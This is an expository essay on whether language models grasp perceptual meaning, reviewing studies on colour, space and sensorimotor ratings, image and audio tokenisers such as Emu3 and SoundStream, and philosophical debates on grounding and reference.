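In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether language models arrange colour words the way people perceive colours. They started from a survey in which 51 English speakers had named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the samples people had given that name and located the average in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. CIELAB has one axis for lightness, one from green to red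 and one from blue to yellow.

The researchers then ranked pairs of colours from most to least alike, once by distance in CIELAB and once by the similarity of a model's vectors for the two names. When the researchers placed the names in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, two models of the time, scored between 0.23 and 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A score of 0.25 means the two rankings agree on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. It came mostly from broad groups, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, and the order within groups was often wrong. Older, simpler word vectors scored 0.23, so the larger models had learned little more.

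In another test, a linear map predicted the samples' positions in CIELAB much more accurately. That result is less informative, because the researchers represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the names people had given it. Samples that look alike tend to get the same names, so they would have similar vectors even if the name vectors were random.

These models were small by today's standards and were trained to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones, not to predict the next token. Xie and Alanwar cite other work in which language models' colour vocabularies balanced simplicity and precision nearly as well as human languages do. They also cite a finding that models' embeddings recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions. This result fits the coarse groups that Abdou and colleagues found.

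People born blind show that language can convey how colours relate to one another. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Some other associations with colour don't depend entirely on sight either. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

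### Naming the rest from a few examples

Michael's octopus knew how colour words were related and needed only a few examples on land to start using them correctly. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. They put labelled examples in the prompt and left the models' weights unchanged. For colours, each example paired a name with an RGB code, three numbers that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. For directions, each example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, labelled "northeast" if the 1 was in the top right corner.

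The models then had to name cases unlike those in the prompt. For example, one prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others close to red, and the test included navy blue. Another prompt contained north and east, and the test included south and west.

GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so the researchers repeated the test with every colour rotated to a different code. This kept the relations between colours but made any memorised codes useless. They also rotated the compass directions. A hiker who is wrongly told that east is north will conclude that west is south, and a model that relies on relations should make the same adjustment. In another test, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations too.

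| GPT-3's correct first answers | Original | Rotated | Random names | Guessing among words of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, such as left and top | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference to the scores, while random names cut them by half or more, so GPT-3 must have used the relations. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions. The marking for colours was lenient, counting "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", so the 11% for random names is a fairer baseline than guessing. But GPT-3's wrong answers also tended to be close. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random.

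RGB codes and grids of zeros are still text, so Durt could say that the prompt only supplied more co-text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that their method works only for things that are easy to write as numbers, and that more complex visual input would probably lose too much detail. Even so, GPT-3 had learned enough about colours and directions from text that a few examples helped it name others.

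### Where places are and when things happened

Text contains a lot of geographic information, partly because writers tend to mention nearby places together. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that some properties of maps can be recovered just from which words occur together.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether the Llama 2 language models encode where places are. The researchers ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity at the end of each name. For places the probe had not seen, predictions from the largest model had an R² of 0.91. The R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are fairly obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (0.84) and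 when songs, films and books came out (0.89).

A probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model recorded only which country each place was in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its own training data. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. The share averaged 16%, compared with 7% when the probe's training included the country and 50% for guessing. The probe usually got the missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence of a map, because the model might instead sort places into regions of various sizes.

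They also gave a smaller Llama 2 model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". Changing the activity of a single neuron that tracked release dates changed the decade the model predicted, so the model uses at least some of its information about dates.

People can know where the Caspian Sea is without visiting it, and most people know where most places are only from maps and from what others have told them. A model trained only on text is therefore at less of a disadvantage with places than with colours.

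### Which animals are white

Studies of people born blind also show which facts about appearance are hard to pick up without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. The sighted participants grouped polar bears with sheep and swans because they are white, and pigs with flamingos because they are pink, while the blind participants formed no such groups.

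If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, colour should have been the easiest of the three for them to learn, because sighted people describe it most consistently. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it has a red breast.

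People can also know an object's colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. But blind people do understand a lot about how colour works. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a later study in which blind and sighted people made much the same inferences about the colours of objects they had never heard of, based only on each object's type.

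Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model is trained on. Blind people may rarely hear that polar bears are white, but the fact will appear many times in a model's training text. Blind people's difficulty with animal colours is therefore no reason to expect the same difficulty in models.

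### Ratings of thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on a much wider range of words. They used two published surveys in which more than 4,000 people had rated English words on a set of features. Seven of these features, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, are not directly about the senses or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern moving parts of the body. The comparison on the sensory and movement features covered 4,442 words.

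The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. When they asked how much the model experienced things through the senses, it replied that it had no body, so they instead asked how much "human beings" did.

| Feature | GPT-3.5's correlation with people | GPT-4's correlation with people |
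|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The last three rows come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). In that version, GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 for the seven general features and 0.35 for the senses and movement. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57.

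People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as other people did. They tested four models on seven general features, and in 16 of the 28 comparisons the model showed no sign of doing worse. This was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people write less about how they move than about what they see, or because understanding movement depends more on having a body. The ratings fit either explanation. Some of the weak scores may also come from trouble with the task itself, since PaLM returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words.

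### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that are closely tied to vision in people's ratings. The strength of this tie explained 70% of the variation in improvement between features. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because how an object looks reveals a lot about how it would feel.

But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in more than their use of images, and OpenAI has not published the details of their training. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4. They present this as further support for their conclusion that models have trouble with the senses and movement. However, DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so its result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's scores without images.

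Accepting images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts both images and text. Its vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, a lower correlation than GPT-3.5's in the earlier study. The researchers then fine-tuned it on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On the test words, its correlations rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven features. Ratings of some words can't fully teach a model how people experience others, so the model probably already had much of the information.

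Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings of the senses even improved the model's English ratings of movement. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training reorganised the model's representations. The training may also have taught the model how to express, as a rating, what it had already learned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the senses, with no ratings to predict, helped much less.

More recent models still differ from people on a related task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models, including leading ones, list properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between their answers and people's. It also found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore contain information about human experience that is missing from the properties it lists.

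### What red looks like

Someone born without a sense of smell could correctly rate how strongly people experience a flower by smell, because the rating is a fact about people and flowers. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people's ratings for touch from 0.32 to 0.83 without giving it any experience of touch. Even a perfect score on these tests would be evidence that a model knows which things have which sensory qualities, but not that it knows what those qualities are like.

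Knowing what something looks like includes being able to recognise it by sight. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which on first seeing them. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children and teenagers who gained useful sight after treatment. They could tell objects apart by looking, but at first they could not match them to the objects they knew by touch. A text-only model can't attempt such a task until developers give it visual input, which they now routinely do.

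The other part is the experience of seeing red. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour from inside a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees a ripe tomato. Some philosophers reply that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new fact. If they are right, a text-trained model with a camera might gain at least some of those abilities. But if Mary learns what seeing red is like, testing whether the model can pick out red things would not show whether it had learned the same.

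Text may be unable to convey that experience even between sighted people. Xie and Alanwar recall Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a community in which everyone has a box that only its owner can look into, and everyone calls the contents a "beetle". People can use the word in conversation whether or not their boxes contain the same thing. Similarly, two people who have always sorted strawberries and limes the same way could write the same sentences about colour even if red looked different to each of them. A model could not learn from those sentences what red looked like to either person.

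## Pictures and sound as tokens

A photograph of a strawberry can record the red light coming from it, which a sentence can only describe. Many current models accept photographs and audio recordings as well as text. One common method converts them into token IDs, so that next-token prediction works on pictures and sounds as it does on words.

### A codebook for pictures

A 256-by-256 colour picture has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel has three 8-bit values, for red, green and blue, so the picture takes 1,572,864 bits. A model that treated every value as a token would need 196,608 predictions for one small picture, most of them about slight differences between neighbouring pixels.

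Text tokenisers shorten their input by merging frequent pairs, but exact patterns of pixels seldom recur. Most image tokenisers instead use a method from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the picture into a coarse grid of vectors, each describing roughly one patch.
2. The program compares each vector with every entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, and replaces it with the nearest one. That entry's position in the list is the token ID.
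3. A decoder, another network, looks up the entries and rebuilds the picture from them.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the codebook has three entries: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2) for a patch, the distances to the entries are 0.92, 0.22 and 1.20, so the patch gets the ID of the second entry.

For small pictures, *Muse* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a tokeniser whose encoder reduces 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 16 by 16 vectors. The codebook has 8,192 entries, which is 2¹³, so each ID takes 13 bits. The whole picture takes 256 × 13 = 3,328 bits, about 473 times fewer than the original pixels. Muse learns to fill in hidden IDs instead of predicting the next one, but a next-token model can use the same kind of IDs.

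The encoder, codebook and decoder learn by rebuilding pictures, without labels. A small change to the encoder's vector usually doesn't change which codebook entry is nearest, so the algorithm has no signal for which way to adjust the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues got around this by calculating how the chosen entry should change to improve the picture, then applying that correction to the encoder's vector. They also added terms to the loss that pull the entries and the encoder's vectors towards each other. A later design, VQGAN, adds a discriminator trained to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones.

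A text tokeniser can restore the original text exactly, but an image tokeniser loses detail. Van den Oord and colleagues found that rebuilt photographs looked only slightly blurrier after a 42-fold reduction in bits. They also compressed frames from a simulated 3D world to just 27 bits each. The room's layout largely survived, and the decoder made up plausible textures for the walls.

Some codebook entries go unused, like text tokens that have an ID but almost never occur. According to *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* (2024), a conventional VQGAN with 16,384 entries used only 11.2% of them on a standard collection of photographs. Newer methods avoid much of this waste. *End-to-End Vision Tokenizer Tuning* (2025) describes one that has a codebook of 262,144 entries and updates all of them at every training step.

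### Stacked codebooks for sound

Sound needs a further step, and *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. A recording has 24,000 samples a second, and the encoder produces one vector for every 320 samples, or 75 a second. If the compressed sound is limited to 6,000 bits a second, each vector gets 80 bits. A single codebook would then need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a million billion billion, which no computer could store.

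They use eight codebooks of 1,024 entries instead. The program picks the entry in the first codebook nearest to the vector, subtracts it, then picks the entry in the second codebook nearest to the remainder, and so on. In the two-number example, subtracting (1, 0) from (0.9, 0.2) leaves (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), the program picks it, which leaves (0, 0.1) for the third. The decoder adds the chosen entries together and rebuilds the sound from the sum.

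Each choice among 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the sound takes 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second. The eight codebooks store 8,192 vectors in total but allow 2⁸⁰ combinations. Uncompressed sound with 16 bits per sample would take 384,000 bits a second, or 64 times as much.

In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) used the same rate of 75 vectors a second and codebooks of the same size. They varied the number of codebooks during training, so a single system can trade quality against size. This works because the first codebooks capture the coarse structure of the sound and later ones add detail, as *HARP* (2026) notes. Stacked codebooks are still standard, and *HE-NAC* (October 2026) describes learned codebooks as their foundation.

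### Image vectors without a codebook

In the other common method, which doesn't use a codebook, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors. A small network converts these to the form the language model uses for its embeddings, and the model receives them alongside the text embeddings. The encoder is often CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. *EIM* traces the design to ClipCap, which connected CLIP to GPT-2.

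Researchers often call these vectors "visual tokens", but they have no IDs and come from no fixed list. They therefore keep the detail that would be lost by rounding each one to a codebook entry. However, softmax can assign probabilities only to a fixed list of options, so a model that uses these vectors can take in pictures but can't produce them by ordinary next-token prediction. *Emu* (2023) got around this by training a model to predict image vectors as well as text tokens. A separate diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, then turned the predicted vectors into an image.

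The number-sequence argument is about token IDs, which these image vectors don't have. But a sceptic can restate the first premise in terms of vectors, since the model still receives numbers and does arithmetic on them.

### Emu3, one transformer for text, pictures and video

In *Emu3* (2024), Xinlong Wang and colleagues used codebook tokens for pictures and video, and a separate tokeniser for text. They trained a transformer with 8 billion weights from scratch to predict the next token in all three. Its design follows Llama 2, a text model. The main change is extra rows in the embedding table for 32,768 image codes.

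The tokeniser turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 codes, or 4,096 tokens. Four frames of video at that size also take 4,096 tokens. A typical training sequence contains a caption, the picture's resolution in plain text, and then the codes row by row. In some sequences the caption comes last, so the model also learns to predict descriptions from pictures. Because pictures take so many tokens, the developers gave each image token half the weight of a text token in the loss.

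The transformer receives only the ID of each code, not its codebook vector, so it has to learn how each code is used, as it does with "berry". It also has to learn that pictures have two dimensions. With a line-break token after each row, the code for the patch directly above the current one is 65 places back in the sequence. Othello-GPT similarly had to learn that its tokens stood for squares on a grid.

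After pretraining, the developers trained one version further on selected pictures and human preferences, and another on questions about pictures. Human raters compared pictures made from 100 prompts and scored Emu3's higher overall than those of SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, and about the same as those of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures match their prompts, Emu3 scored 0.66, compared with 0.55 for SDXL and 0.67 for DALL-E 3. GPT-4V had rewritten the test's short prompts in more detail for Emu3, which helped its score.

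Emu3 had mixed results on questions about pictures. In their summary, the developers report a higher average over twelve benchmarks for Emu3 than for LLaVA-1.6, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. But in their detailed results, Emu3 did better on 7 of 15 benchmarks, mainly those with charts, documents, diagrams and science questions, and LLaVA-1.6 did better on the other eight. Emu3 can also continue a video by predicting codes for the next two seconds from the previous two, and repeating this can extend the clip further.

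An earlier model, Meta's Chameleon, used the same approach with fewer codes. *MoMa* (2024) reports that Chameleon was trained on about 10 trillion tokens and had a single vocabulary of 65,536 entries, including 8,192 image codes. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that Chameleon adds a picture to a document by generating 1,024 image tokens in a row, which a decoder turns into pixels. Chameleon scored only 0.39 on GenEval. Its coarser codes may partly explain the difference from Emu3, but the two models also had different training data.

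*Emu3.5* (2025), the newest version of Emu3 with a published design, has 34.1 billion weights and a codebook of 131,072 entries. Its developers trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos that total roughly 790 years of footage.

| System | Picture size in pixels | Codes per picture | Codebook entries | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
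| Muse, small pictures | 256 × 256 | 256 | 8,192 | 3,328 |
| Chameleon | 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 13,312 |
| Emu3 | 512 × 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 61,440 |
| Emu3.5 | 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 17,408 |

Emu3.5 is a less pure example of next-token prediction than Emu3. After the main training, its developers adapted it to predict a picture's codes in parallel, which made generating pictures about 20 times faster. They also trained its tokeniser partly to match the features of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. Human descriptions had therefore influenced the image codes before the main model was trained on those codes.

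According to Xie and Alanwar, most systems that combine text with other data convert images, sound and robot actions into tokens, though researchers also use the word "token" for continuous vectors. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about whether they use discrete tokens or continuous vectors.

### Speech without text

In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) applied next-token prediction to sound alone, training a model on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts. When the model used only SoundStream codes, it continued a recording in the same voice and with the same background noise, but its speech was often close to babbling.

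They therefore added a second kind of token, taken from a network that had learned to fill in hidden stretches of speech. The researchers sorted that network's internal vectors into 1,024 clusters and used the cluster numbers as token IDs, 25 for each second of sound. They call these "semantic tokens", though the evidence shows that they capture which speech sounds occur. In a test of telling apart similar sounds from one speaker, such as "bit" and "bet", the error rate was 6.7% with semantic tokens and 22.4% with SoundStream codes. But semantic tokens were much worse for rebuilding the sound. AudioLM first predicts the semantic tokens for a whole passage, then uses them to predict SoundStream codes.

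AudioLM learned a good deal about English. Given a real word and a similar invented one, such as "brick" and "blick", it assigned the real word a higher probability 83.7% of the time when the word occurred in its training speech. It preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones 64.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, listeners heard three seconds of real speech followed by seven seconds that were either real or generated by AudioLM. They could not reliably tell which they had heard, and were right 51.2% of the time.

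AudioLM learned this without written words, but the sound of someone saying "strawberry" is still form, because it is no more closely connected with the fruit than the spelling is. Photographs and recordings of the things people talk about, such as a barking dog, are more closely connected with those things.

### Codes caused by light

Suppose Emu3's training data contains a photograph of a cat with the caption "A cat asleep on a chair". The photograph's codes depend on the light that reached the camera from the cat, so they would have been different if a dog had been on the chair. Training connected codes like these with the word "cat". On a causal account of reference, a text-only model lacks this kind of connection. Emu3 also has words and pictures in a single network, unlike the text models in the matching experiments. Bender and Koller had made an allowance for training on captioned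 photographs.

Durt's objection to sensors applies to Emu3, since image codes are more data that relates to other data. *The Singleton Fallacy* similarly argues that a language model's understanding does not extend beyond "the structural properties of the input modality". The relabelling proof partly supports this view. Engineers could shuffle the numbers assigned to Emu3's image codes and text tokens together and get an equivalent model, so a token's number does not indicate whether it came from an image or from text.

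But the shuffled model works only if its tokeniser uses the shuffled numbering too. When a cat appears in front of the camera, the tokeniser and transformer together still produce the word "cat", so the proof leaves the connection between cats and the whole system intact. Whether that connection is enough for knowing what the tokens mean depends partly on whether we ask about the transformer or about the system that includes the camera. Searle faced the same choice when he imagined himself inside the robot.

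In practice, the connection is less direct than the example suggests. Emu3's training pictures include some that other AI systems generated, and many of its captions came from a model that the developers had trained on about a million descriptions from GPT-4V. People also learn words from drawings and from one another, so an indirect connection doesn't rule out reference. But only some of what Emu3 learned from was "caused by light from things."

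Harnad requires more than a causal connection, because his internal copies of sensory patterns must preserve how similar two things look. A codebook can lose this similarity, since two nearly identical patches of brown may get IDs 40 and 7,311, whose embeddings start out unrelated. The model can relearn the similarity from how the codes are used, much as text models learn about spelling. Continuous image vectors, which don't need a codebook, preserve the similarity from the start, so they are closer to what Harnad proposed.

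Pictures can also settle which side "left" refers to, a question that text leaves open. Emu3 receives the codes in each row in a fixed order, so it can connect captions containing "left" with codes from one side of the picture.

### Whether a matching scene helps predict a word

A model that accepts pictures might still predict words only from other words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether next-token prediction alone teaches a model to use the scene.

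The study used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. It gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. The tokens for "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as those for any two words, so the model had to learn the connection.

In a typical test, the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability of the spoken token "book" as the next word, then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured it again. The benefit of a matching scene is

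G = log P(word | matching scene) − log P(word | different scene)

averaged over 100 nouns, with ten sentences for each noun and 99 alternative scenes. If a matching note gives "book" a probability of 0.08 and a different note gives it 0.01, the benefit is 3 bits.

The benefit grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer kind of network. It hardly appeared in an LSTM, an older kind that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. Early on, a word's benefit depended largely on how often its two tokens had occurred near each other. This dependence later weakened while the benefit kept growing, so how often the tokens occurred together can't fully explain the benefit.

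The researchers then looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer that carried the connection. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which forms its own weighted mixture of earlier positions. Certain heads, mostly around layers 7 and 8, moved information from the noun in the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads. Switching them off made the spoken word harder to predict, while switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference:

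| Training steps | Average number of aggregate heads | Loss, all heads on | Loss, random heads off | Loss, aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

The "scenes" in this experiment are words that a transcriber wrote down. The model learned that two arbitrary symbols go together, which is what Harnad's learner does with a Chinese dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect with one another.

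Their second experiment used photographs and is better evidence. They trained transformers on conversations about pictures and supplied the pictures as continuous vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. Another program made the mismatched scenes by repainting the part of each photograph that contained the object. The object's name was again easier to predict from the original photograph than from the repainted one, though the effect was smaller.

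The connection also took longer to form. At 20,000 training steps, switching off the aggregate heads was not significantly more harmful than switching off random heads. By 100,000 steps it was, with a loss of 9.42, compared with 8.84 for random heads and 8.24 with every head on. The researchers found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized model, but did not test the effect of switching them off.

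Wu and colleagues argue that grounding in Harnad's sense requires a causal link between symbols and things, and that matching patterns of vectors, as Schnaus and colleagues did, shows only a correlation. The interventions by Wu and colleagues show that the image vectors affect the predicted word, and the object affects the image through the camera. This is strong evidence that the word depends on what is in the picture. Durt could still say that predicting "book" when a book is visible is not the same as knowing what books are for.

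### Nerves deliver signals too

The brain receives light and sound only as electrical pulses along nerve fibres, and a pulse from the eye is much like one from the ear. If receiving only uninterpreted signals prevented a system from knowing what words mean, people could not know either.

We can roughly compare the rates at which nerves and tokenisers deliver information. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from recordings of guinea pigs, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. At that rate, the 61,440 bits of an Emu3 picture equal about six thousandths of a second of vision. Estimates for hearing range from 8,000 bits a second for one ear, made in the 1950s, to about 100,000, made in the 1980s. SoundStream's rate of 6,000 bits a second is not far below the lower estimate. But people with poor sight still know what cats are, so a lower rate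 alone wouldn't explain why a model didn't know.

The arrangement of the signals is a better candidate for a difference between nerve signals and tokens. Neighbouring points on the retina respond to neighbouring parts of a scene, and similar light produces similar activity. Codebook IDs preserve neither kind of closeness, although a model can recover the layout from the order of the sequence. Continuous image vectors are more like nerve signals in this respect, so the difference depends on how the system is designed.

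A more important difference is that people's actions change what they see and feel next. A child who sees a cat can walk round it, or reach out and find that it moves away. Emu3 learned from stored files that people had chosen, and nothing it did affected what it received next. The Dutch children who watched German television were in a similar position, and they did not learn German. A robot that learned from its own movements would be more like the child with the cat, even if all its sensors produced token IDs.

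The comparison with nerves therefore shows that "it cannot know what they mean" does not follow from "it receives only numbers". Durt's argument doesn't rest on that inference alone, because he also holds that understanding depends on a shared life with other people, which neither a camera nor an optic nerve provides. The comparison also doesn't show that vision is required. People born blind know what cats are, and a security camera can record cats without knowing anything about them, so image input is plausibly neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to be about the world.

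## Whether a name in a model's output refers to anyone

Most people who use the name "Peano" have never seen the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, even in a photograph, but they can still talk about him. Suppose a language model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If "Peano" refers to him here, the sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved, in 1931, that no consistent set of axioms a machine could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. If the name refers to nobody, the model's output only looks like a false sentence.

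*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways a sentence containing the name "Peano" could appear. Luke, a logic student, reads the sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. Some ants wandering through sand leave a track that happens to look the same. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing else about him, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. The dispute is over whether a model's output is more like Luke's text or the ants' track. Whether the model itself refers to anyone is a separate question, since a photocopier can print a name that refers to Peano without talking about him.

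### Names passed from person to person

On an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is that he proved incompleteness, but it was Gödel who proved it. The theory therefore implies that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and that Luke's message is true, which almost nobody would accept.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name's history matters more than the speaker's beliefs in determining whom it refers to. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others learn it from them. Kripke's example is a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but has forgotten where, and who could not distinguish him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. The man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because the chain of speakers who passed it to him began with Feynman.

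Putnam made a similar case for general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have made a mistake, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. They rely on experts who know the difference. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet each group's word referred to the liquid on its own planet. Philosophers call the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind externalism.

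Bender and Koller treated a model's training text as form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the text also has a history. Its writers used "Peano" to refer to Peano, whether or not the model can discover this. Luke couldn't discover it from his article either. On this view, whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen take the model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence, though not decisive, that it does.

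They end with a thought experiment about a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and to hold fairly normal conversations, most people would presumably say he had joined the linguistic community and was referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and readers will naturally assume he has thoughts and intentions.

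### Whether passing on a name takes an intention

Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not satisfy this condition, so his "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark. If models have no intentions, they may not satisfy the condition either.

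Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can't be demanding, since young children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention to speak as others do is not enough, because many people share a name. Suppose a model tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If a famous boxer dominated the uses of "Muhammad" in its training text, they argue, a purely causal theory might imply that the name in the answer refers to the boxer. They also say that the model has a single vector for the name, but as with "bat", that is true only of the embedding table. The customer's details in the prompt are also a more immediate cause of the name in the answer than anything written about the boxer.

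Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that the purpose of Kripke's condition is to exclude cases like the aardvark, where someone stops using a name as others do. Koch thinks that people need the intention to use a name as others do only when they first pick it up. After that they use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. A model's design can also exclude such cases, because its developers train it to use words as people use them in the training text. Koch therefore concludes that the names a model uses refer even if the model has no mental states.

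Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial, because nobody has established that people learn words by adjusting vectors, and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that the argument requires only that models continue people's practice of using a name, by whatever mechanism, and that someone who could never apologise or give a warning could still refer to Peano.

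Green prefers a different argument for the same conclusion. A person who knows Swahili grammar but not the meaning of "Mbwa anabweka" can produce it as a sentence, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar too, so their words should also keep their usual meanings. Koch objects that the speaker must at least intend to be speaking Swahili, since someone whose cough sounds like "go" has not said "go". But knowledge of grammar played no part in producing the cough, so Green could exclude it without mentioning intentions.

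Koch's own argument has a gap, because a model can be made to depart from common usage. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is an aardvark and asks what Napoleon eats, a sensible answer will be about ants and termites. The user has started a new chain of reference, and the chatbot has followed it. This fits Koch's general idea that reference comes from earlier users, but if the model were designed merely to copy its training text, the name would have referred to the emperor.

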